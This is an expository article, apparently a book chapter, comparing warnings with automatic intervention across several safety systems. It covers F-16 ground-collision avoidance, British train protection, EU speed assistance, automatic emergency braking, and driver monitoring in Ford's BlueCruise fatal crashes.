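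In 2014 the American Air Force put such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), into service on the F-16 fighter. Like the enhanced terrain warning in airliners, it uses a stored map, but it also continuously predicts the path an emergency recovery would take from the aircraft's present position. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. The pilot can override it.

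Auto-GCAS's designers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing a collision third, which is why the system waits so long to act. A fighter diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 177 metres of height every second, so a warning that gives the pilot two seconds to react has to come about 350 metres higher than an automatic recovery. Pilots who fly low on purpose would hear that warning constantly. By the time Auto-GCAS acts, almost any pilot who was aware of the ground would already have pulled up, so its action rarely conflicts with what the pilot wants.

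Auto-GCAS also helps pilots who can't respond to a warning. During a 2016 training flight, a student passed out in a hard turn and his F-16 dived at supersonic speed. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive before the student regained consciousness. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited Auto-GCAS with saving at least ten F-16s and eleven pilots. Such counts depend on judging what would have happened without the system, but there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious.

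Auto-GCAS and MCAS both move the aircraft's nose without the pilot's consent. Much of the difference in their records comes from how often each could be wrong and for how long. MCAS acted on one sensor in ordinary flight and activated repeatedly. Auto-GCAS acts for a few seconds, when doing nothing is nearly always worse, and then stops. Airliners could not simply adopt Auto-GCAS, because they cannot roll as quickly or pull 5 g. An automatic recovery would have to begin much earlier, when a false prediction is more likely and an attentive crew may have another plan.

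### A warning that drivers learned to cancel

Railways have a longer record of both advice and intervention at the same place, the red signal. British Railways began to install its Automatic Warning System (AWS) widely in the 1950s. Magnets between the rails, about 180 metres before a signal, indicate whether the signal is green. If it is, a bell rings in the cab. If not, a horn sounds, and the brakes come on automatically unless the driver presses a button within two to three seconds.

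Pressing the AWS button silences the warning and cancels the automatic braking. AWS therefore resembles the machines that act unless a person vetoes them, and the veto takes one push. A black-and-yellow disc then reminds the driver that the last signal called for caution, but AWS does not check whether the train slows down.

The horn also does not distinguish between a red signal, a single yellow (prepare to stop at the next signal), a double yellow (an earlier caution) and some speed restrictions. On a busy commuter line, a train may follow another through one yellow signal after another. A driver who hears 100 horns a day on 200 working days will make 20,000 presses a year, nearly all of them correct. The press becomes a reflex that the driver can perform without taking in the signal. The horn's warnings were accurate and drivers responded promptly, but the machine could check only that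 they had pressed, not that they had taken in the signal.

On 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains commuter service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, in west London, and ran into an express. The crash killed 31 people, including both drivers, and injured more than 400. The commuter train's driver had cancelled the Automatic Warning System (AWS) horn. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that he had probably believed the signal allowed him to proceed. The signal was hard to see among other equipment, and low sun was shining on it. If he took it for yellow, the horn would have seemed to confirm his mistake, because it sounds for both yellow and red.

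The inquiry did not leave the blame with the driver. He had qualified less than two weeks earlier and had not been warned about the signal in training, although other drivers had passed it at red eight times since 1993. Railtrack, which ran the infrastructure, had failed to act on those incidents. British Rail had already tested a technical remedy, full automatic train protection, on the same line, but by 1995 the industry and the government had decided that it cost too much to fit nationally.

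### Brakes that the driver cannot cancel

The cheaper remedy was the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which regulations made compulsory at the most important signals by the end of 2003. At a red signal, a radio transmitter on the track triggers the brakes of any train that passes it. A pair of transmitters further back does the same to trains approaching too fast to stop. The train measures how long it takes to travel between the two. If they are 15 metres apart and the timer runs for one second, any train going faster than 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) brakes. The driver cannot prevent this by pressing a button, and the brakes stay on for at least a minute.

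TPWS aims to stop trains within the stretch of clear track that normally lies beyond a red signal, so some still pass the signal itself. The standard layout can do this at speeds up to about 75 mph. British trains passed roughly 600 signals at red in 1999–2000 and about 300 a year a decade later. Over the same period, the industry's estimate of the accident risk from these errors fell by about 90% from its level of March 2001. With half as many errors and a tenth of the risk, each error is on average about a fifth as dangerous as before, which is consistent with TPWS limiting how far trains run past the signal.

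The figure is an estimate from a risk model, because fatal collisions were too rare to count. TPWS was also not the only cause of the fall. Railtrack's successor made signals easier to see, train companies taught more cautious driving, and stronger carriages replaced old ones that crumpled easily. But better training and visibility would mainly reduce the number of errors, so they explain the second part of the fall less well.

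Drivers could still defeat TPWS after it had stopped their train. In several incidents, the driver assumed that the equipment was faulty, reset it and drove on past the red signal without making the required call to the signaller. Later equipment shows more clearly why the brakes came on. An automatic stop still needs to be followed by a clear explanation, because the driver has to understand what happened before the train can safely move.

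The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises the train throughout its journey instead of only at single points. Track equipment or a radio link sends the train its speed limits and how far it may go. The onboard computer calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time. For a train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared, this is about 135 km/h at one kilometre from the stopping point, 95 km/h at 500 metres and 43 km/h at 100 metres. The driver sees the permitted speed on a display and drives as usual while staying below it.

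If the train goes too fast, the system responds in steps. With a permitted speed of 100 km/h, a warning sounds above 104 km/h, the ordinary brakes come on above 105.5 and the emergency brakes above 107.5. The margins widen at higher speeds. The system therefore advises the driver first, and takes control a moment later if the driver does not react. The warning is more informative than the AWS horn because it sounds only when the driver is doing something wrong. A driver who needs to pass a stopping point, perhaps because equipment has failed, can select an override, but only at low speed or standstill and with the signaller's permission.

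Enforced braking still depends on the wheels gripping the rails. In October 2024, a train in mid-Wales slid through a passing loop on a line with ETCS and struck another train, and a passenger died. The wheels had too little grip for the brakes to stop the train, whether the driver or the system applied them.

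## Warning the driver or braking the car: speed and collision assistance

If a train driver ignores an ETCS speed warning, the system soon applies the brakes. Intelligent speed assistance, compulsory on every new car in the European Union since July 2024, lets the driver override it. To prevent collisions, carmakers first used warnings alone and then added automatic braking, and crash records show how much difference the braking made.

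### How European speed assistance works

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules. The car has to work out the speed limit from a camera, a stored map or both. It must recognise a sign with a number on it within two seconds of passing it, but only if the sign is undamaged and in plain view for at least a second, without fog, heavy rain or dazzling sun. Signs without a number are harder because the car also needs data on the national rule. In many countries, for example, a town's name board means 50 km/h. Some limits depend on the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing, and the car may ignore these conditions and assume the most common case. If it has to guess, it must show a question mark next to the number.

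When the car exceeds the limit, it must respond in one of four ways, which the maker chooses:

| Response | What the driver notices | When it starts | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed sound | the displayed limit flashes, then a tone or voice | flashing within 1.5 s, sound after 3 to 6 s | 5 s of sound |
| Delayed vibration | the displayed limit flashes, then the accelerator vibrates or pushes back | flashing within 1.5 s, pedal after 3 to 6 s | 12 s at the pedal |
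| Resisting pedal | the accelerator pushes back | within 1.5 s | 20 s |
| Speed control | the car cuts engine power and may brake gently | within 1.5 s | until the driver overrides it |

The regulation calls the two delayed versions "cascaded". The sound or vibration follows only if the driver is still speeding after six seconds at just above the limit, or after three seconds at 30% above it.

The maximum durations are meant to limit annoyance, but they also mean that a driver who holds a steady 65 km/h in a 50 km/h zone hears at most five seconds of sound. The car generally has to warn again only after the speed has dropped below the limit or the limit has fallen, so a driver who keeps drifting only slightly above 50 and back may hear the sound many times.

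The warning also depends on the speed shown on the speedometer, which in Europe may be higher than the car's true speed but never lower. A driver travelling at 49 km/h in a 50 km/h zone can therefore get a warning because the speedometer shows 52, although the manufacturer may allow a tolerance of up to 3%.

None of the four versions is a hard limit; the resisting pedal and speed control are both soft limits. The driver must be able to override speed control, for instance by pressing the accelerator harder, and the manufacturer must not require the driver to floor the pedal to do so. Speed control then stays off until the car is back at the limit, the driver has released the accelerator for more than six seconds, or the limit drops.

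The driver can also switch off the whole system, or just the warning or speed control, until the next time the car starts. Turning it back on must not take more steps than turning it off, but the regulation sets no minimum number of steps for either, so one button is enough. The Commission calls the system a "best-effort" aid and leaves the driver responsible for obeying the limit.

### Trials of advice, resistance and enforcement

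The Commission wanted to offer options that were "comparably safe and effective". The trials support the claim that all the options reduce speeding, but not the claim that they reduce it equally.

The largest trial of intelligent speed assistance took place in Sweden from 1999 to 2002. Several thousand drivers used different versions for more than a year, and speeding fell with every version, according to the *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In an American study of frequent speeders, a warning at 8 mph over the limit also reduced speeding compared with the same drivers' earlier behaviour. These drivers had volunteered, so people who would refuse such a system may respond less.

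Trials like these measure speed, because even several thousand drivers have too few serious crashes to compare. Researchers then estimate the effect on crashes, commonly by assuming that injury crashes vary with the square of average speed and fatal crashes with its fourth power. By this rule, if average speed falls by 5%, injury crashes fall by about 10% (0.95² = 0.90) and fatal ones by about 19% (0.95⁴ = 0.81).

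Carsten and Tate (2005), in *Intelligent speed adaptation: accident savings and cost–benefit analysis*, forecast how speed-limit systems would affect crashes in Britain. If every car had a system that only advised the driver, they expected about 10% fewer injury crashes and 18% fewer fatal ones. A system that made it impossible to exceed the limit would prevent 20% of injury crashes and 37% of fatal ones. The hard limit would prevent about twice as many because the fastest drivers can't ignore it. The forecasts assume that the car knows the right limit.

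In a British trial that Lai and Carsten describe in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation deliver?* (2012), 79 drivers had a speed limiter that they could override. They sped less while it was active, but those who had intended to speed overrode it more. An overridable limiter therefore seems to help people who exceed the limit by accident more than people who mean to.

The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, objected to the sound option. It argued that drivers are more likely to switch off audible warnings because they find them annoying. It preferred a pedal that pushes back or a system that limits engine power. The argument is plausible, since passengers also hear a sound, while a pedal bothers only the driver. But people who have agreed to test a system in a trial are a poor guide to what drivers will do over years of ownership.

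### How often the car shows the wrong limit

Drivers have more reason to switch off a warning that is often wrong. To be approved in Europe, a car must show the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance on a test drive of about 400 km. It must also do so for at least 80% of the distance on urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways, each measured separately.

Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation that works for insurers, thinks this is the wrong measure. In June 2026 it published results for three cars, counting how often each was right when the limit changed. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that the worst car was right for 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the changes, while the best scored 98.39% and 90.3%. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*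 identifies these cars as an MG ZS and a BMW i5, respectively, and reports that Thatcham did not penalise delays of up to two seconds.

The two measures differ because limits change most often on short stretches of road. A 100 km drive might include one 40 km stretch of motorway, ten 3 km stretches of country road and thirty 1 km stretches in towns, each with a new limit. If the car misreads ten of the town limits and corrects itself halfway along each stretch, it is wrong for 5 km in total. It is therefore right for 95% of the whole distance and 83% of the distance in towns. That is good enough for approval, but the car was right at only 31 of the 41 changes, or 76%.

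Distance is a fair measure of how long the driver sees a wrong number, but drivers mostly look at the display or hear a sound when something changes, so the share of changes is closer to what they experience. Neither measure distinguishes limits read too high from limits read too low. A car that reads 30 in a 50 zone gives false alarms, while one that reads 70 stays silent when it should warn. *On-road driving* by Euro NCAP, the organisation that gives new cars in Europe their safety stars, calls overestimates potentially dangerous and underestimates frustrating.

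Underestimating the speed limit affects careful drivers most. Someone who never exceeds the limit will hear only false alarms, however accurate the system is, while a habitual speeder will hear mostly true ones. Careful drivers, who need the warnings least, therefore have the most reason to distrust them.

All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in British law, such as 5, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham's engineer suggested filtering them out, which should be easy because the list of legal limits is short. These errors matter more when adaptive cruise control uses the displayed limit to set the car's speed, because the car may then brake or accelerate sharply instead of only giving a false alarm.

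Three cars are a small sample, though Thatcham says they represent 10% of the systems in new cars. Thatcham also did not measure how many drivers switch the system off, so its warning that drivers will is a prediction.

A Euro NCAP demonstration drive with five other cars showed the same pattern. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* reports that a Volvo EX90 was right at 76% of changes and for 80% of the distance, and scored 78% overall. A Mazda CX-80 was right for 98% of the distance and scored 87% overall. If the overall score is the average of the two measures, as the Volvo's figures suggest, the Mazda was right at only about 76% of changes. The route was much shorter than the official test's, and Euro NCAP warned that the figures were not representative of the cars' real performance.

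### New ratings for speed warnings

Euro NCAP now tests speed assistance much more thoroughly. Until 2025 it used a route of only 100 km. *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (Euro NCAP, 2024), a November draft of the new rules, calls for at least 2,000 km in different countries, by day and night. It gives two points if the system identifies the speed limit correctly over more than 80% of the distance, and two more if it does so at more than 80% of the changes in limit. On Thatcham's figures, the BMW would earn all four points and the MG only two.

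Autocar's *New NCAP crash tests target "annoying" ADAS, reward buttons* says the on-road checks are meant to make drivers more willing to accept the systems. Losing points can lower a car's rating by a star but does not keep the car off the market, and legal approval still depends on distance alone.

In the United States, where no federal rule requires speed assistance, the IIHS published its draft test in June 2026. Testers first switch the system off three times and check that it comes back on each time the car restarts. They then drive past signs on a closed track to see whether the car displays the new limit. Finally, they pass a 25 mph sign and a 45 mph sign at 5 to 9, 10 to 14 and at least 15 mph above each limit, and watch for 30 seconds each time to see how the car warns the driver.

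Many American systems let the driver set how far above the limit the warning begins. The IIHS tests each car on the most lenient setting that the car keeps after a restart, so a car cannot score well with a strict default that the driver can permanently relax. The test track is straight, the signs meet the official standard and the weather is fine, so the test would not detect most of the errors Thatcham found. The institute will decide how to award ratings after a first round of tests.

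### How much switching off costs

If all drivers were alike, a system's benefit would be its effect when on multiplied by the share of driving done with it on. A warning that prevents 10% of crashes when on, and stays on for 90% of driving, would prevent 9% of all crashes. A speed limiter that prevents 20% when on would prevent 8% if drivers used it for 40% of their driving. An intrusive system can therefore be more effective when on and still prevent fewer crashes overall.

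However, some drivers speed more than others. Suppose a third of drivers do two-thirds of the speeding, and only they switch the system off. The system then stays on in two-thirds of cars but can affect only a third of the speeding.

An IIHS survey published in 2025 found that more than 60% of American drivers would accept a system with audible and visual warnings, and about half would accept one that slowed the car. People who accept a sound in a survey can still tire of it after a month, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the European Transport Safety Council.

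The regulation requires carmakers to collect better evidence. They must report how much of the time or distance people drive with the system on and off, separately for each of the four responses, and how often drivers observe or override the displayed limit. National approval authorities had to pass the totals to the Commission in July 2024 and at least every six months for the next two years.

Such figures bear directly on the argument about sound warnings, but they can mislead. Makers may collect them from their own test fleets or from owners who agree to share data, and owners who volunteer a record of their speeding are probably not typical. Different cars also attract different buyers. If sports saloons have pedals that resist and small family cars have warning sounds, differences in how often drivers switch the systems off may reflect the drivers rather than the systems.

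### Collision warning and automatic braking

Some collision systems only warn the driver of a likely crash with the vehicle ahead, while others brake the car. Drivers rarely switch these systems off, so crash records give a clearer comparison of warning and automatic action.

Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates*, used police records from 22 American states for 2010 to 2014. For most systems, she compared cars that had the optional equipment with cars of the same models whose buyers had not paid for it. She counted crashes per insured vehicle in which the car ran into the one ahead:

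| System | Reduction in all such crashes | Reduction in those with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 27% | 20% |
| Automatic braking at low speed | 43% | 45% |
| Warning and automatic braking | 50% | 56% |

The gap makes sense, given how far a car travels while its driver reacts to a warning.

People who pay extra for safety equipment may drive more carefully, which would exaggerate the benefit of both systems. Cicchino adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and sex, but insurance records do not show how cautious a driver is. The figures for warning alone and for warning with braking also came largely from different car models, so part of the gap may be due to better sensors or different buyers.

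A study of a single manufacturer avoids some of this. *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Production Active Safety and Advanced Headlighting Systems* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2019) matched police reports to the equipment on 3.7 million GM vehicles. Warning alone reduced these crashes by 21%, and warning with automatic braking reduced them by 46%.

This study compared crashes the system should prevent with control crashes, which it should not affect. Suppose cars without automatic braking run into the car ahead 200 times for every 200 control crashes, and cars with it do so 100 times for every 200 control crashes. The system would then seem to have halved the crashes it targets. People who drive a lot have more crashes of both kinds, so the method largely cancels out differences in mileage.

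The method fails if the system also affects the control crashes. Researchers often use crashes in which the car is hit from behind as the control, but a car that brakes suddenly may get hit this way more often. Cicchino found 20% more such crashes among cars with both warning and braking. If that increase was real and a study used those crashes as its control, a measured reduction of 46% would shrink to about 35% (1 − 0.54 × 1.2), which is still clearly more than 21%.

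Later systems seem to work better. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and the American government pool data, covered 98 million vehicles in its 2025 results. Automatic braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. It reduced crashes with pedestrians by only 9%. Pedestrians can step out from behind a parked car, which leaves the system much less time to brake, and many are hit in the dark.

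### Lane warnings and lane-keeping

A lane-departure warning alerts a driver who crosses a line without signalling, while lane-keeping assistance steers or brakes the car back into the lane. Both prevent fewer crashes than automatic braking does. Cicchino (2018), in *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates*, found that cars with the warning had 11% fewer relevant crashes and 21% fewer relevant crashes with injuries. In the GM study, the warning alone reduced relevant crashes by about 10%, and the warning with lane-keeping reduced them by about 20%. PARTS reported in 2022 that lane systems reduced single-vehicle road-departure crashes by only about 8%. As with braking, the system that acts did better in the GM study, but the gap is smaller and the studies count different kinds of crash.

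The state of the driver explains part of this. In *Prevalence of driver physical factors leading to unintentional lane departure crashes*, Cicchino and Zuby (2017) examined serious crashes in which a car drifted out of its lane and found that about a third of the drivers had been asleep or otherwise incapacitated. A warning might wake a dozing driver but won't help one who has had a seizure. Lane-keeping can return that driver's car to the lane, but the car may drift out again a few seconds later.

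Drivers also switched lane systems off. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018), in *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?*, checked 983 vehicles brought to dealerships for servicing. Collision systems were on in 93% of the vehicles that had them, and lane systems in only 51%. One reason must be that the lane warning can go off whenever a driver changes lanes without signalling. If people signal only 44% of their lane changes, as the study of everyday driving found, more than half of their deliberate lane changes can set it off. Collision systems seldom warn drivers about something they have just chosen to do.

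When the IIHS repeated its check on newer vehicles, nearly nine in ten had their lane systems on, up from 51%. More of the newer systems vibrate or nudge the steering wheel instead of beeping, and some turn back on every time the car starts. The check could not distinguish drivers who liked the system from those who had given up switching it off.

### The American braking rule

Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to put automatic braking on nearly all their American cars and light trucks. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so. The standard was low, though, because a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and the other at 25 mph.

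A 2024 federal rule, FMVSS 127, goes much further, requiring both a warning and automatic braking, including for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. The government estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.

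Carmakers must comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate by September 2029. On 24 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes this as an extension, but it is still a proposal, open for comment for 60 days, so the 2029 deadline stands for now. The agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models found that the cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

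The main carmakers' association sued in early 2025 to block the rule. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, says the case is still pending. The association considers it unrealistic to require cars to stop from 62 mph without contact, and predicts that cars built to do so will brake erratically.

A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared must start braking 0.8 seconds before impact to stop from 25 mph, and two seconds before impact from 62 mph. The time needed to swerve around an obstacle hardly changes with speed, and is about one second on a dry road. The system can therefore wait at 25 mph until braking is almost the only way to avoid a crash, but at 62 mph it has to brake while an attentive driver could still be planning to change lanes. The designers of Auto-GCAS avoided most conflicts with pilots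 by having the system wait until the last moment, but a car cannot wait that long if it is to avoid a collision entirely at motorway speed.

Automatic braking for no reason is also worse than a false warning, because the car behind may not stop in time. *NHTSA*, an article in Land Line, a magazine for American truck drivers, describes a federal investigation into 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks had braked with no obstacle ahead. In some cases the truck came to a complete stop in its lane. We can learn little from 18 complaints about how often this happens, and a truck's system may behave differently from a car's.

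Road-safety campaigners oppose the delay. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which finds it odd that the government should postpone the braking rule while speeding up approval of driverless cars that depend on the same technology. The association's objection applies mainly to the 62 mph requirement and is a weaker reason to postpone better detection of pedestrians after dark. NHTSA has asked carmakers and the public for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

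## Cars that steer while the driver supervises

Partial driving automation (Level 2) steers and controls speed for as long as an hour, whereas automatic emergency braking acts for a second or two after the driver has failed to brake. Level 2 reverses the advisory arrangement, because the machine acts and the driver has to notice when it fails. The driver keeps final authority and can override the system by braking or turning the wheel.

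### Taking back control

Suppose the lane markings run out ahead of a car travelling at about 112 km/h. If the car detects this, it sounds a tone to ask the driver to take over. The driver notices the tone, looks up, works out what the road and traffic require, and then steers or brakes. If the car does not detect it, the car fails silently, with no tone. The driver then has to notice the problem from the road or the car's movement, and there is no limit to how long that can take.

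Most experiments measure how long drivers take to resume control when the car asks them to. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a review of 129 such experiments. Average times are commonly two to three seconds, but in a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. At 31 metres per second, a car covers 59 metres in the shorter time and almost 800 in the longer. This range shows that a system designed for the average driver would leave many people too little time. Some of the slow drivers were probably just taking their time, though, so we can't infer from these results how they would respond in an emergency.

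A driver who has looked back at the road may not yet understand the situation. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, a hazard appeared just after the driver had looked back, leaving about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. Drivers who had been looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds to respond on average and crashed more often than those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds, who took 1.5 seconds and did not crash. People are also more likely to miss hazards when they rarely encounter them. In a laboratory study with brief views of road scenes, people missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one.

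A long warning makes mistakes less common, but the system can give one only if it detects early that it will need help. Mercedes-Benz's first Level 3 system, which lets the driver do other things, was designed to give ten seconds' notice. It worked only on certain motorway sections and at up to 60 km/h, a speed at which a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds. Level 2 systems work at much higher speeds and do not guarantee any notice.

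### San Antonio and Philadelphia

In two fatal crashes in 2024, BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, failed without warning the driver. On certain mapped motorways, BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph, as long as they keep watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, describes both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

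On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling through San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. It hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver, whose blood alcohol level was about four times the legal limit. Investigators could not establish why the Honda had stopped. Police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. He said that he had been following directions to a charging station and might have glanced at the screen. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in view for about 12 seconds. Shortly before the crash, another driver had changed lanes in time to avoid it.

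On 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks in Philadelphia where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died. One was standing beside the cars and the other was getting out.

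The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver in Philadelphia had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre; the legal limit is 0.08. She had also used cannabis, but the blood test could not show how recently. Because of her speed, the Elantra could have been visible for only about five seconds instead of nearly eight. A car ahead of her swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them until late. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 59 metres to stop from 45 mph and 124 metres from 72.4 mph.

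Neither driver braked or steered before the crash, nor did the car. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a vehicle and cause the car to brake unnecessarily. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never detected it moving. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Drivers are unlikely to discover it themselves, because the car slows for moving traffic every day and they seldom meet a vehicle stopped in their lane.

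Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars, but it would brake only if the combined camera and radar signal reached the highest of six confidence levels. In Philadelphia, this signal first registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest level. The command for a collision warning came within the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even if it sounded. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to brake in such conditions. In hands-free mode, avoiding a stopped car at night and at motorway speed therefore depended entirely on the driver.

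### What the camera counted as attention

BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to check that the driver is watching the road. The cars in both crashes gave an alert after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, but a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 could spend 96% of the journey looking away without ever getting an alert.

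In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After these glances he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively. The monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

The car had already alerted the driver 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The Honda was about 267 metres ahead at the second alert, which ended at least five seconds before impact, so he must have looked up while the Honda was still at least 167 metres away. At that speed, a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds could have stopped in about 130 metres. The second alert therefore came early enough for him to stop, and he responded to it, but the response it required was too brief to be much use.

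The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This estimate seems slightly too high, because the glance that caused the first alert must have begun at least 34 seconds before the crash. The recorded glances account for about 10 to 13 of the last 30 seconds, and nobody knows where he was looking for much of the rest.

In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. A photograph from the monitoring camera shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen whenever he looked at the phone. They could not examine the driver's phone, so she was probably using it, but this is unproven. She was drunk, so she may also have been looking at the road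 without taking it in, which the system was not designed to detect.

Euro NCAP's current test for driver monitoring is stricter:

| | Ford system in the crashes | Euro NCAP test |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | alert after 5 seconds | alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | not added up | 10 seconds in any 30 count as distraction |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks |
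| Phone at the top of the wheel | counts as looking at the road | system must detect it |

A rule that adds up short glances away from the road would probably have caught the pattern in San Antonio, unless the driver looked at the road for two seconds in between, though even this rule measures only where the driver is looking.

### Escalating alerts and lockouts

If a BlueCruise driver keeps looking away, the alerts become more forceful. A driver who is looking at the instrument panel first gets a message there, then a chime three seconds later. A driver who is looking anywhere else off the road gets both at once. A continuous sound follows, then a signal the driver can feel. If the driver still does not look at the road, the car slows to about 10 km/h, or stops if it cannot detect the lane lines. This sequence is useful when a driver has fallen asleep or passed out, while a distracted driver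 can end it at the first step by glancing at the road.

A lockout penalizes repeated inattention by preventing the driver from using the system again, typically for the rest of the trip. A lockout that counted only ignored alerts would not have affected either driver, since both had responded. One that counted every alert might have affected the driver in San Antonio, who got two within 21 seconds. However, a lockout also returns the driving to the person who was not paying attention. That may make a bored driver more alert, but a drunk driver is dangerous with or without the system.

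Frequent alerts can also become routine. In a study of everyday driving that the NTSB cites, a system that required hands on the wheel issued a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. If briefly touching the wheel silences the warning, drivers may learn to do it without thinking, as British train drivers did with the warning button in their cabs.

The NTSB asked Ford to make its monitoring system add up short glances away from the road, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and time its alerts to keep those glances short. It also wanted BlueCruise to limit speeding more strictly and to work only when automatic emergency braking was on, because drivers could switch the braking off. Ford's speed-limit function was optional and let drivers set the cruise speed up to 20 mph above the limit. In Philadelphia, the car was travelling 27 mph above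 the limit. The NTSB, which can recommend such changes but not order them, asked NHTSA to require better monitoring in all new Level 2 cars.

### What Ford learned before launch

Before the NTSB published its findings, Ford defended BlueCruise in The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. Ford said it had built in extensive safeguards, including the camera, and that neither customers' comments nor its own research since the launch had shown that drivers found the technology confusing. It also said BlueCruise was safer than driving unassisted if drivers paid attention. That condition leaves out the main danger, which is inattention, and most new cars already have automatic braking, so unassisted driving is not the most useful comparison.

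The newspaper also reviewed confidential studies from before the launch. In 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with General Motors' hands-free system. Eighty percent missed the first signal to take back control, a flashing green light, but noticed later ones. One in four wrongly believed the car would steer itself back if it left its lane.

In a 2019 study of Ford's own system, which was still in development, 60% of drivers had the same false belief, and more than half pressed the wrong cruise-control button. When Ford simulated an event that required a takeover, 10% did not respond to the first prompts, even though they were in a test and presumably expected something to happen. Ford says it then improved the graphics and messages, and that nearly all participants in its pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive.

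Better explanations may prevent some mistakes, but they would probably not have prevented the crash in San Antonio. The driver had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and investigators concluded that he understood the system. Experience can make the problem worse, because a driver who has watched the car handle an empty motorway a hundred times has good reason to expect it to do so again.

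In an IIHS survey cited by the NTSB, 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their Level 2 cars as fully self-driving. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported more non-driving activities while driving.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

The best available evidence on crash rates is a 2024 IIHS study. It compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic braking and lane warnings. After adjusting for other factors, including headlights, the institute did not find lower crash rates with partial automation. It concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience.

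The study does not settle the question for current cars, because the Nissans were from 2017 to 2019 and the BMWs from 2013 to 2017. It could also easily have missed an effect in either direction. As an invented example, suppose that drivers use the system for 10% of their mileage, mostly on motorways, and that 5% of their crashes happen during that mileage. If the system halved those crashes, the total would fall by only 2.5%. If it doubled them, the total would rise by 5%. To detect such a difference, researchers would need to know whether the system was on during each crash and how far people drive with it on.

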